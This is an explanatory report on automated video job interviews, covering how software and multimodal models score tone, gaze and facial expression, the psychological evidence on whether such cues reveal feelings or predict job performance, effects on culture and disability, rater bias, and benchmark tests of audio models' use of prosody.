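# Automated hiring with video and language models: reading tone, gaze and expression, monitoring the results, and the cost of correcting bias

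## How automated video interviews work

An automated video interview is a job interview on video that software scores in whole or in part. In an asynchronous interview, the candidate reads each question on a screen and records an answer alone. In a live interview, a person or an AI agent asks the questions. Nearly all of these systems use the candidate's words. Some also use nonverbal cues, of which this report covers tone of voice, gaze and facial expression.

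Adoption is growing fast, but the available figures measure different things. An analyst interviewed in *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, published in July 2026 by SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, described adoption "at scale", strongest in frontline, campus and early-career hiring, and estimated that 95 per cent of buyers were buying such a product for the first time. Mearian (2025), in *Employers are Using AI to Interview You*, reported a survey by the testing company TestGorilla in which 21 per cent of US organisations used generative AI for at least initial interviews. In a 2026 survey by the hiring-software company Greenhouse, reported in Recruiting Headlines' *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview*, 63 per cent of 2,950 active job seekers said an AI had interviewed them, 13 points more than six months earlier, and 70 per cent said that nobody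 had clearly told them beforehand.

None of these figures measures video interviews alone, since an AI interviewer may also work by chat or telephone. The closest is from Resume Genius' *AI Impact on Hiring 2026*, where 18 per cent of hiring managers reported AI-assisted video interviews, against 58 per cent who used AI to screen résumés. The 77 per cent of HR leaders who use AI weekly or daily, in HireVue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report*, include people who use it to write job descriptions. These figures do not make clear how many employers score a candidate's voice or face.

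### From webcam to ranking

In an automated video interview, a candidate for a call-centre job might get a question about a time when they had to adapt to a big change. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, describes interviews of this kind at the vendor HireVue, where four of the five authors worked. A typical interview had five or six questions. Candidates had about three minutes for each question and used an average of a minute and three-quarters.

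The webcam and microphone produce a file with video and audio tracks, and speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript. HireVue uses a service called Rev.ai for this, according to its *AI Readiness Guide*. Candidates can drop out at this stage for reasons unrelated to the job. HireVue's help pages list low volume, a background hum, too few words and a "very strong accent" among the causes of an unusable transcript, and one unusable answer leaves the whole interview without a score. The company's process then calls for a retake. Anyone comparing scores between groups should count these candidates separately, because they have no score.

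Next the software turns the recording into numbers called features. A feature can be as simple as whether the word "customer" occurs or how long the longest pause lasted. A scoring model then combines the features. To build the model, developers usually have people rate many recorded answers, then use a training procedure to adjust the model until its scores are close to the human ratings. The rating the model is trained to reproduce is called the *training label*. If one rater gives an answer 3 and another gives it 4, the label is 3.5. Liff and colleagues hired thirty raters and trained them on a five-point scale, with sample behaviours running from "novice" to "expert". At least two raters scored each answer.

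A score affects a candidate through thresholds, tier labels and pass marks, which HireVue leaves to the employer. HireVue's *Explainability Statement* (2022) includes a flow chart with three example tiers. Recruiters advance candidates who score 67 to 100 per cent. They watch the interviews of those who score 36 to 66 per cent, then advance, hold or reject them. They watch interviews that score below 36 per cent "if volumes are insufficient", and hold or reject those candidates. The chart is consistent with HireVue's statement that the hiring company alone takes the final decision, but a recruiter who follows it may reject a low scorer without watching the recording, so human review mostly affects candidates in the middle tier.

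### Three designs

What a score can reflect depends on what reaches the scoring model. The oldest design measures nonverbal cues one by one. Audio software tracks pitch, loudness and pauses. Face-tracking software finds points on the face in each frame and estimates from them the angle of the head and the movements of facial muscles, which researchers code as "action units" (the pull of the lip corners in a smile is one). The system boils the whole answer down to a row of summary figures, and a statistical model weights them, for instance like this:

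score = b₀ + b₁ × (mean pitch) + b₂ × (total pause time) + b₃ × (share of frames with a smile) + …

Training finds the weights b that bring the scores closest to the labels. A measured-feature system has direct evidence about tone and expression but only a rougher estimate of gaze, mostly from the head. It takes little account of context, so a smile during a story about a dismissal counts the same as a smile at a joke. However, an auditor can inspect the weight b₃ and remove it. Researchers are still developing such systems. *AI Augmented Recruitment Interviews* compared facial activity measured on video with electrical activity in the muscles, then tried a prototype in recruitment-like interviews.

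A transcript-only system discards the audio and video once it has transcribed the answer. An answer gets the same score whether the candidate delivers it firmly to the camera or mumbles it at the desk, provided that the speech recognition transcribes both correctly. The transcript may keep some traces of delivery, such as "um"s and false starts, but it contains no record of gaze or expression. Hu, Zong and colleagues (2026) note in *EMMR* that most methods that use large language models to assess personality from interviews still rely mainly on transcripts.

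HireVue's models, as Liff and colleagues describe them, belong to this type. Their inputs are flags for which words occur, plus 768 numbers from RoBERTa, a language model that represents words in context. A ridge regression, which is a linear model that holds down large weights, turns these inputs into a score. A further penalty during training shrinks the score differences between demographic groups but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The developers deliberately left out voice and face, citing earlier findings that nonverbal features can widen group differences and that some models using facial images work less well on people with darker skin.

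Voice and face may still have influenced the scores indirectly, because the raters who supplied the training labels watched the videos. They were told to judge only content, but a warm voice could still have raised their ratings. A transcript model will reproduce that preference wherever warm speakers also choose different words.

A multimodal model processes words, sound and video frames together. Developers can simply ask one for a score or train it on rated interviews, and the results differ greatly. Wang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *E-AVI*, had GPT-4o, now an old general-purpose model, rate answers from RecruitView, a public collection of 2,011 recorded responses. Given no examples, it tended to rank the answers in the opposite order to human raters, with a rank correlation of −0.42. Their own system, which writes down timestamped observations about speech, sound and picture and then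 learns from human ratings how to weigh them, reached 0.54.

Such a model has access to all three cues in principle, but in practice it receives only a small sample of the video frames. Google's *Video understanding*, the developer documentation for its Gemini models, gives a default of one frame per second and notes that fast action may lose detail. Each frame becomes 66 tokens (the units in which a language model takes in data) at low resolution and 258 otherwise. A 105-second answer therefore reaches the model as about 105 stills, out of some 2,600 that a camera would record at 25 frames per second. The model gets a fuller record of the sound, at 32 tokens per second.

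The briefest facial expressions last a quarter to half a second, according to *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026). If an expression lasts d seconds and the model receives f frames per second, the chance that at least one frame captures it is d × f, provided that product is below 1. At one frame per second, the model misses between half and three-quarters of these expressions and gets only a single frame of each of the rest. *TDMM-LM* (2026) lists brow raises, lip twitches and brief smirks among the expressions missed.

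Developers can raise the frame rate, but at 25 frames per second and 258 tokens a frame, the images from that one answer take about 680,000 tokens. More frames do not always help, either. Agarwal and colleagues gave two models from 2025 the same emotion clips at rates from 1 to 25 frames per second. Accuracy improved up to about 5 frames per second, then declined, eventually falling below its level at 1. When they shuffled the frames, specialised emotion classifiers lost about 15 per cent of their score, while the general-purpose models did about as well as before. This suggests that the general-purpose models had been treating each clip as an unordered set of still images.

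Newer work tries to avoid the trade-off. *OmniEncoder* (2026) keeps one light token for each of 25 frames per second, intended to capture motion and gaze direction, and retains full picture detail only twice a second. Recent Gemini models also have an "agentic" mode, in which the model selects which parts of the transcript, sound or picture to load. This is useful for finding a scene in a long film, but in a hiring test the model could process one candidate's face in detail and another's hardly at all.

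Faces also take up little of the frame. If a face fills a tenth of it and the tokens are spread evenly, the face gets about 26 of the 258 tokens, or 7 of the 66, and the eyes perhaps one or two. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that models inferred gaze from the direction of the head, whatever the eyes were doing, and ruled out resolution as the explanation in their tests. A model that does this would mistake a candidate who faces the camera while reading notes off the edge of the screen for one who is looking at the camera.

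### Who says they analyse voice or face

Vendors openly disagree about whether to assess candidates' tone, gaze and expression. Gartner's *Video Interviewing Software Reviews and Ratings*, a market listing, describes some advanced products as analysing facial expressions, nonverbal behaviour and intonation. SAP's *Streamline hiring with AI-driven video screening* advertises a product that uses "facial expressions, tone, and language" to assess soft skills and then ranks the candidates. Tavus, which sells AI agents that hold live video interviews, claims that its perception model detects "the mismatch between confident words and nervous body language". The company says the agent uses this reading to steer the conversation and may offer encouragement, and that recruiters can receive a perception analysis alongside the transcript and scores. Tavus does not make clear whether looking nervous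 lowers a score.

HireVue dropped facial analysis from its assessments, as Maurer reported in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (2021). The company states in its *AI Explainability Statement Summary* (2022) that its tools do not assess tone of voice either.

### What "reading confidence" involves

The claim that software can read confidence combines three separate steps. The software has to detect a cue, such as a steady voice or eyes that stay on the camera. It then has to infer from the cue a passing state (this person is calm just now) or a lasting trait (this person is self-assured). Finally, the employer has to assume that confident people do this particular job better.

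Perception is the easiest part to check because its output can be compared with the recording. Two annotators working with Wang and colleagues compared 870 of E-AVI's written observations with the recordings. They found full support for 89.5 per cent of the observations about the text, 77.4 per cent of those about the picture and 74.8 per cent of those about the sound. They did not count the cues that E-AVI had missed.

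A recording cannot settle which state or trait lies behind a candidate's voice or expression. A steady voice may come from rehearsal, and a hesitant one from speaking a second language. In the system of Hu and colleagues, a model lists cues such as raised eyebrows or rising intonation and names an emotion. A language model then removes duplicates and hedged readings such as "might be nervous" from the list, and a further stage combines the result with the candidate's answers to score personality traits. Any doubt recorded in the first stage is therefore lost before the traits are scored. The system does not establish how the personality score relates to job performance.

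Training labels can make the inference even less reliable. In *The Impact of First Impressions on Hiring* (2019), Zuloaga, then HireVue's director of data science, examined a public set of 10,000 YouTube clips, each about 15 seconds long. Online raters had judged the speakers' personalities, and they rated better-looking people higher on every measure. Zuloaga concluded that the data captured how people perceive personality more than how they display it. A model that matched those labels perfectly could therefore have learned only to predict first impressions.

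When a prediction depends on a chain of weak correlations, the overall correlation is weaker still. In an invented example, the software's reading correlates 0.8 with the actual cue, the cue 0.3 with the trait, and the trait 0.2 with job performance. If the steps form a simple chain, with no other route from the recording to job performance, the correlations multiply, and 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 is about 0.05. Reading the cue perfectly would raise that only to 0.06, so better cameras and higher frame rates cannot help much when the later correlations are weak.

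### The basic measures

*Reliability* is how closely repeated measurements, or different raters, agree about the same candidate. A correlation of 1 between two sittings means that they rank everyone identically, and 0 means that the first doesn't help predict the second. Liff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 for applicants who sat HireVue's interviews twice, about six weeks apart on average. The reliability of the human ratings was 0.66.

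*Criterion validity* is the correlation between a selection score and a later outcome such as job performance. The same study found an average of 0.24 across five employers and 1,124 people, which means that someone who scores one standard deviation above the mean performs, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation above mean performance. The models' scores correlated much more strongly with the human raters' scores, at 0.66. Both figures are called validity, so a buyer should ask which one a vendor is quoting.

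*Incremental validity* is the predictive power that one source of information adds to the others. If predictions from the transcript alone correlate 0.24 with performance, and predictions from the transcript and voice together correlate 0.27, the voice adds 0.03. This is the right measure for nonverbal cues because people who sound confident often choose confident words too, and the transcript already contains those words. Liff and colleagues did not test the incremental validity of nonverbal cues, and they want substantial evidence on it before employers use these cues to select people.

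The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. If 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men advance, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, slightly below the 0.8 used in the American four-fifths rule. The ratio can change when the employer moves the threshold, even if every candidate's score stays the same.

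## What psychology shows about tone, gaze and expression in interviews

Psychologists were studying nonverbal cues in job interviews decades before software could score them. Their research bears on whether a face or voice shows what a person feels and, separately, on whether candidates who make a good impression go on to do the job well. The findings matter as much for software as for human interviewers because both use the same cues.

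### Whether faces show feelings

An interviewer who sees a smile and concludes that the candidate is happy is inferring a feeling from a facial movement. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) sets four tests that a movement must pass before anyone can safely make this inference. The tests include reliability, which here means that people who feel the emotion usually make the movement, not that raters agree, and specificity, which means that people who do not feel the emotion rarely make the movement. Both patterns must also hold across studies, settings and cultures.

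The reviewers counted a rate of 70 to 90 per cent as strong evidence, 40 to 69 per cent as moderate and 20 to 39 per cent as weak. They relied on a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, covering anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. On average, people made the predicted face in 22 per cent of emotional episodes, with rates for single emotions ranging from 11 to 35 per cent. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* cites Barrett's figure that adults in urban cultures scowl, as predicted, 30 per cent of the time when they are angry.

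Most studies do not report how often people make an expression without feeling the matching emotion, so specificity is harder to judge. The available examples are discouraging. Psychologists long took the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and creases the corners of the eyes, as a sign of real happiness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled this way. Interaction with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the winner felt.

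Low specificity does a lot of damage when the emotion is rare. Suppose that candidates are angry in 5 per cent of interview moments and scowl in 30 per cent of those. Suppose also that they scowl in 10 per cent of all other moments, perhaps because they are thinking hard. The last figure is invented, since nobody has good data on it. Then:

P(angry | scowl) = (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.14

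About six scowls in seven would come from people who were not angry, even if the software detected every scowl perfectly.

Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured spontaneous facial expressions during emotional events in a small, remote society. Researchers had only asked people there to interpret faces. They could reliably tell pleasant expressions from unpleasant ones, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear as a threat. The reviewers concluded that commercial "emotion recognition" detects facial movements and that it is premature to infer feelings from them.

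### The reply from defenders of shared expressions

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found similar numbers in a later meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions*. Emotions and their predicted expressions occurred together at an average rate of 0.13 when they counted only complete expressions and 0.23 when they included partial ones. The intensity of the reported emotion correlated 0.30 with the intensity of the expression. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably come with their predicted expressions.

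Defenders of the older view drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), they noted that the association was as much as one and a half times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 per cent of the meta-analytic effects reported in personality and social psychology. They also objected to some exclusions, such as leaving studies of amusement out of the main analysis of happiness, and argued that a fuller set of studies would have shown a stronger link.

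Both sides have a point, because they apply different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that facial expressions and feelings are connected, but expression then accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in feeling (0.30 squared), which leaves much room for error about any one person. The stricter standard is the relevant one for hiring, because each decision is about one person.

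Some defenders, including Keltner and Cordaro in Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, also no longer rely on the face alone. They accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and look for signals in the combination of face, gaze, voice and movement. That is a reasonable argument for studying several channels together, but it doesn't establish that the combination works for an individual candidate.

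The best large-scale evidence for shared expressions has the same problem. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) recorded 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 short videos. Most of the reactions came from people in North America, Europe and Japan. The researchers averaged viewers' expressions for each video and used them to predict the average feeling viewers reported. The predictions correlated 0.70 with the reports in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Predictions from one person's face were only modestly accurate.

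Averaging over many viewers cancels out individual habits, but an employer judges one candidate at a time. The researchers also told participants to use their faces expressively, because some people in a pilot said they had suppressed their reactions. Candidates have stronger reasons to control their expressions than people watching clips at home. Several of the researchers worked at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-reading software.

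Other studies measure what people see in a face, not what the person feels. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 5,833 people in six countries imitate expressions from photographs and rate them on 48 emotions and mental states. Using a neural network trained on the ratings, they identified 28 dimensions of meaning. Like the YouTube personality ratings that Zuloaga examined, these ratings are observers' impressions, which may be wrong.

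Employers also ask about different emotions from the ones in these studies. Barrett and colleagues mention a database search that returned more than 700 entries on facial expression and the six classic emotions, but fewer than 70 for a list that included interest, shame and guilt. There is likely to be even less evidence on confidence, enthusiasm or engagement, which vendors typically claim to measure.

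### Nonverbal cues and interview ratings

Nonverbal cues affect how interviewers rate people. In *Speaking without words*, Martín‐Raugh, Kell and colleagues (2023) combined 63 studies with 4,868 participants. Eye contact had an estimated correlation of 0.45 with interview ratings, and head movement 0.43. Professional appearance, mostly clothes and grooming, had the highest correlation, at 0.62.

In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Martín-Raugh writes that interviewers take sustained eye contact as a sign of trustworthiness, sincerity, conscientiousness and even intelligence. They also prefer voices that vary pleasantly in loudness, speed and pitch, which candidates may find hard to change. Candidates with stigmatised features, including birthmarks, pregnancy and visible tattoos, received lower ratings. Facial expressions and professional appearance affected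 ratings more in studies with more women, which suggests that interviewers expect women to smile and dress well and mark them down when they don't.

The effects were larger in laboratory studies than in real interviews. Martín-Raugh explains this by saying that people playing applicants have little reason to give good answers, so raters have less other information to judge them by. In an earlier meta-analysis by Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi, candidates' verbal and nonverbal behaviour also correlated more strongly with ratings in the laboratory (0.41) than in the field (0.32).

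The two meta-analyses reached different conclusions about whether structure helps. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers against a set scale. Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi (2009), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, concluded that self-presentation affects unstructured interviews most. Martín‐Raugh and colleagues found that structure made little difference to the effect of nonverbal cues. The results may differ partly because the 2009 analysis also covered tactics such as self-promotion, which a fixed list of questions leaves less room for. Standard questions alone may not stop raters from rewarding eye contact.

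It is also unclear whether raters respond to the small movements that software can count. *Nonverbal Behavior in Selection Interviews* (2024) used short extracts from 70 structured mock interviews. Ratings of interview performance rose with several broad impressions and with an attractive voice, and fell when the candidate seemed anxious. The small cues showed no correlation with performance. But with 70 interviews, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed weaker effects.

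### From a good rating to good work

These correlations are all with the interviewer's rating. Where researchers have measured later job performance, the correlation is much weaker. Barrick and colleagues found that impression management (tactics such as self-promotion and flattery) correlated 0.47 with interview ratings but only 0.15 with job performance. Those tactics are largely verbal, so the figures can't be applied directly to tone or gaze, but they do show how far an interviewer's impression can exceed a candidate's later performance.

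Interviews as a whole do better than that. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-estimated the validity of the main selection methods in 2022, and SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, published by the American society for industrial and organisational psychologists, summarises the results:

| Selection method | Estimated correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 |
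| Job knowledge test | 0.40 |
| Biographical data, empirically scored | 0.38 |
| Work sample test | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 |

Structured interviews replaced cognitive ability tests as the top-ranked predictor of job performance because researchers changed how they correct their data. When an employer hires on a test, the people hired all have fairly high scores. This narrow range shrinks the correlation between score and performance, so researchers adjust it upward. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier meta-analyses had inflated many estimates by applying the same correction to studies of existing staff who had not been selected on the test.

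Another correction allows for unreliable performance ratings, usually by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With an observed correlation of 0.30 and a reliability of 0.52, a common rule of thumb, the corrected figure is 0.30 / √0.52 ≈ 0.42. With a reliability of 0.80, it would be 0.34. Sackett and colleagues recommend using local estimates of reliability where possible and making no correction where there is no credible estimate. The 0.24 that Liff and colleagues found for HireVue's interviews is directly comparable with the 0.42 for structured interviews only if both figures have had the same corrections.

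The performance ratings are also disputed. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* argues that often little of the variation in such ratings comes from actual performance. This is a particular problem for research on nonverbal cues, because a supervisor may favour warm, expressive employees for the same reasons an interviewer does. A cue would then appear to predict performance when it had only predicted another person's impression.

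Validity also varies widely around the average of 0.42, and SIOP calls for research into why some structured interviews work much better than others. Interview content probably explains part of the difference. *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) analysed 245 validity coefficients from 86,311 people. Interviews that asked what candidates would do in a given situation predicted best, followed by those about job-related experience, and then those designed to assess psychological traits. The result is old, but it supports asking about the work over trying to read personality.

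None of this makes eye contact a predictor of performance. It is tempting to combine the two main findings, that eye contact correlates 0.45 with ratings and that structured interview ratings correlate 0.42 with performance, and multiply them to get 0.19. That works only if the three form a simple chain. Otherwise, the correlation between eye contact and performance could lie anywhere in the range

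0.45 × 0.42 ± √((1 − 0.45²)(1 − 0.42²)),

which runs from −0.62 to almost 1. The two known correlations say next to nothing about the third, so somebody has to measure it directly.

### Jobs in which delivery is part of the work

The case for scoring tone or expression is strongest for jobs where they are part of the work. Callers only hear a call-centre agent's voice. Receptionists and salespeople spend much of the day talking to strangers, who may leave if the conversation goes badly. An employer can score how clearly a candidate explains a bill without inferring an emotion or a personality trait, because explaining things clearly is part of the job. The interview then works more like a work sample test.

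To rely on this argument, the employer needs a job analysis, a systematic study of what people in the job do and what they need to do it well. The analysis would have to describe behaviour the employer can check, such as "callers understand the instructions the first time", rather than an impression such as "sounds confident". It would also have to show that differences in delivery among current employees lead to different results, preferably ones such as repeat calls or completed sales, which depend less on a supervisor's opinion.

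Beyond a certain point, a more polished voice may not improve job performance. If agents only need to speak clearly enough for the job, it makes more sense to set a pass mark than to rank candidates by vocal polish. And if new staff can learn the right manner in a week of training, there is little reason to select for it.

Even a real link between applicants' expressions and sales needs to be used carefully, because it may reflect customers' prejudices. If customers buy more from women who smile, a model trained on sales data will give women higher scores for smiling, and the employer will be hiring women partly on whether they meet customers' expectations.

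The interview also has to bring out the behaviour being assessed. The judo winners smiled mostly when they had someone to smile at, and a candidate recording answers to a webcam has no one. An asynchronous interview may therefore make a person who is warm with customers look blank and a person who has practised for the camera look friendly. A role-play with a live "customer" would be a fairer test. For most back-office jobs, a job analysis is unlikely to find that facial expression matters.

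### Culture and disability

People who are equally good at a job can differ in tone, gaze and expression. Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, reviewed 21 articles and found that people across cultures produce largely similar expressions, but that the differences depend on whether the expression is spontaneous or posed. This distinction is relevant to job interviews because candidates often pose their expressions.

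In one experiment in their review, Japanese and American students watched stressful films. When a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students masked their feelings by smiling, while the Americans kept the same expressions as before. An interviewer is also a high-status stranger, so a system that treats smiles as signs of ease or enthusiasm could misread candidates who smile out of politeness.

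Errors can also go the other way. In another study, students recalled times when they had felt strong emotions. Hmong Americans and European Americans hardly differed, except that fewer Hmong Americans gave mouth-only smiles when recalling happiness. A system that counts smiles would rate them as less happy without good reason. Cowen and colleagues found that many facial movements accompanied similar feelings in Japan and Western countries but differed in intensity, so a single threshold would misjudge some groups. Human raters don't solve this, because people recognise expressions more accurately in members of their own culture.

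Disability can change the same cues more sharply:

- **Autism.** Some autistic people find eye contact uncomfortable or distracting and look away in order to think. Some speak with flatter or more unusual intonation.
- **Stammering.** A person who stammers may repeat or stretch sounds, or stop silently in the middle of a word. Software that measures pauses will tend to count these blocks as hesitation.
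- **Deafness.** A deaf candidate may look at an interpreter or at captions instead of the camera, and may speak with a different pitch or rhythm. In American Sign Language, lowered eyebrows mark certain questions, and a face-reading model could take them for a scowl.
- **Facial paralysis.** Someone who can't move one or both sides of the face can't produce a conventional smile, however friendly they are.
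- **Low vision.** A candidate may be unable to find the lens, or may turn their head to use the part of the eye that sees best. Models that infer gaze from the direction of the head, as Zhang and colleagues found, would conclude that this candidate was looking away.

People can explain a bill, write code or plan a delivery route without the missing cues, but candidates who lack them could still be rated much lower. If the correlation of 0.45 between eye contact and ratings is causal, a candidate whose eye contact is two standard deviations below average can expect a rating 0.9 standard deviations below average. This would move an otherwise average candidate from the 50th percentile to about the 18th.

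A validation study may not reveal that a cue such as tone, gaze or expression is worthless or misleading for applicants with a particular disability. If only one or two applicants in a hundred have that disability, their results barely affect the overall correlation, and the cue can still predict performance reasonably well across the whole group. An employer who uses these cues therefore needs a way to assess candidates without them. Disabled applicants have already brought legal complaints over automated interviews.

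### Who supplies the ratings

The people whose ratings train the software also differ from one another. In a Brookings working paper, *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022) tested this with 100 real interviews from Aspiring Minds, an assessment company owned by SHL. Two of the five researchers worked at the company, whose product assesses soft skills partly from facial expressions and tone of voice.

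The researchers recruited as graders 926 people in the United States, through an online job marketplace, and 1,133 people in India who worked full time and had experience in human resources. Each grader assessed three randomly chosen candidates from text, sound or video, and rated how likely they would be to hire each one on a seven-point scale. They also filled in questionnaires about their attitudes and how they made decisions.

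Graders' own traits affected the scores. In both countries, graders who trusted their feelings more gave higher ratings, as did those who always sought the best possible option and those who thought their own culture superior. More patriotic graders gave lower ratings only in the United States, and stronger supporters of women's rights did so only in India. Only 317 of the Indian graders passed the attention checks, but the researchers report that excluding the others did not change the results.

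Average ratings did not differ significantly between the video and audio versions, but the picture may still have influenced individual ratings. If seeing the candidates helped some and hurt others, the ranking could change while the average stayed the same.

Much of what the study found is a difference in leniency, and the usual remedy is to average the scores of several raters. Aspiring Minds used at least three raters per video for its original training data and dropped those who agreed too little with the rest. This makes a candidate's score depend less on whether a rater is generous or harsh, but it doesn't remove preferences that most raters share, such as a liking for eye contact. Dropping raters may even strengthen such a preference, because a rater who ignored eye contact would be more likely to disagree with the others and be dropped.

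The test used by Teodorescu and colleagues cannot support their further conclusion that the software corrects several human biases. They subtracted each human rating from the software's score and checked whether the effects of the graders' traits changed sign. The software's score does not depend on who graded the candidate, so the subtraction reverses those effects automatically. A program that gave every candidate a 4 would have passed the test. The study also had no data on the candidates' later job performance, so it could not establish whether the software or the graders had judged them more accurately.

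## Laboratory tests of whether models perceive tone, gaze and expression

In a laboratory test, researchers can check what a model perceives because they know the right answer in advance. They choose the tone an actor uses or the object a person looks at, or trained coders mark each facial movement. The tests cover only perception, not what a cue means.

Results vary considerably between models. The newest models tested are Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Both companies have since released newer models, Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better, but a vendor may be using an older or smaller model than the best available. The scores are therefore more useful for deciding which mistakes to check for than as current error rates.

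### Tone when the words give nothing away

A model can often guess a speaker's mood from the words alone, so a fair test of tone has to prevent this. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces LISTEN, a benchmark of 7,939 multiple-choice questions about short clips. In the largest group of questions, actors speak neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotional tones. Other groups contain speech in which words and voice agree, sarcastic speech in which they conflict, and wordless laughs, sighs and breaths. When a clip contains words, the models answer from the transcript alone, the audio alone and both together.

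With neutral words, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the emotion correctly from the audio 34.9 per cent of the time. Random guessing would give 12.5 per cent. A model may also favour certain answers, so the researchers worked out what each model would score if it kept its habits but ignored the clips:

expected accuracy = Σ pᵢqᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the model's answers that name emotion i, and qᵢ is the share of clips that express it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro this comes to 12.8 per cent, so the model picked up some information from the voice, but it was still wrong about nearly two clips in three.

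Adding the transcript raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 41.7 per cent but lowered that of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model, from 34.0 to 19.8 per cent. The transcript's neutral wording seems to have made Qwen's answers depend less on the voice.

The other groups of questions suggest that ordinary emotion tests overstate these models' ability. When words and voice agreed, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.8 per cent from the transcript alone and 40.2 per cent from the transcript and audio together, a gain of 1.4 points. On sarcastic speech it scored 42.6 per cent, compared with 39.0 per cent for always choosing the most common emotion. On laughs and sighs it scored 15.7 per cent, less than half the score for always choosing the most common answer. A sales demonstration in which a cheerful candidate says cheerful things would not reveal these weaknesses.

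In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested newer models on a more practical task. They produced two versions of the same sentence, for example one angry and one sad, and wrote a spoken reply to suit each. A model heard one version and had to pick the matching reply, so guessing would succeed half the time. Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly 55.2 per cent of the time, or 65.3 per cent when prompted to concentrate on emotion and prosody. GPT-4o scored about 54 per cent with either prompt.

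People found this hard too. Seven students scored between 54 and 72 per cent, and one of the researchers scored 100. With the hint, Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as a typical listener. This is only limited reassurance, because the students' scores mean that typical listeners often disagree about what a tone of voice calls for.

Gemini 3 Pro did far better, at 91.0 per cent, when it was given both versions of the sentence and had to match them to the two replies. It could evidently tell the versions apart, but it often failed to identify what one version conveyed on its own. Interview scoring resembles the harder task, because the system gets only one recording of each answer. An employer could try recording a relaxed warm-up question for comparison, although Miller and colleagues did not test anything similar.

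More context helped the models less than one might expect. In a second task, a speaker grew frustrated partway through a conversation of about ten turns, and the right reply depended on when that happened. Five human listeners scored 88 to 94 per cent. When given a single version of the conversation, every model scored between 47 and 55 per cent, which is close to guessing. Most of the speech in the study was synthetic, but the models failed in much the same ways when the researchers repeated the single-sentence task with human recordings.

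### How much the recording adds to the transcript

An overall accuracy figure mixes what a model heard with what it could have guessed from the words. Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, separate the two by asking the same question with different inputs. O is the model's accuracy with the original recording, and T is its accuracy when a synthetic voice reads out the same words. A is its accuracy with the transcript alone, and AO its accuracy with the transcript and the recording together. They then define two "recording gains":

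S = O − T

H = AO − A

S measures how much accuracy drops when a synthetic voice replaces the speaker's own. H measures how much accuracy rises when the model gets the recording as well as the transcript. S may partly reflect the model's trouble with synthetic speech, and H depends on how well the model combines text with sound. But neither weakness affects the other measure, so a gain that appears in both is probably real.

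The researchers tried this on 92 tasks from six existing benchmarks, with 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Where the words were enough to answer the question, both gains were close to zero, as they should be. The more informative tasks asked either about the recording as a whole, such as the speaker's emotion or the background scene, or about patterns within it, such as which word the speaker stressed or which of two segments was higher in pitch.

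| Tasks | Model | Accuracy (O), % | S, points | H, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3 | 27.7 | 23.8 |
| Whole recording | Mean of 19 open models | 46.7 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Patterns within the recording | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4 | 26.4 | 22.6 |
| Patterns within the recording | Mean of 19 open models | 33.5 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly uses the sound, but its score of about 75 per cent overstates how much. On patterns within the recording, it scored 75.4 per cent, which was 26.4 points higher than without the original voice. It must therefore have got 49.0 per cent right without that voice, through wording, guesswork and other clues in the questions. The open models gained only about three points from the recording, and the best of them, Qwen3-Omni, reached 49.8 per cent on these tasks. The 75.3 per cent score on the whole-recording tasks is not a success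 rate for emotion, because those tasks include recognising speakers and scenes.

Employers could use the same method by having a synthetic voice read out candidates' answers word for word and comparing the scores. If the scores barely change, the system is making little use of tone, even if the vendor advertises tone analysis. If they change a lot and the vendor says that tone doesn't count, the employer should ask why. The comparison needs many answers and more than one synthetic voice, since a single odd-sounding voice could shift the scores.

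### Prosody that models register but do not use

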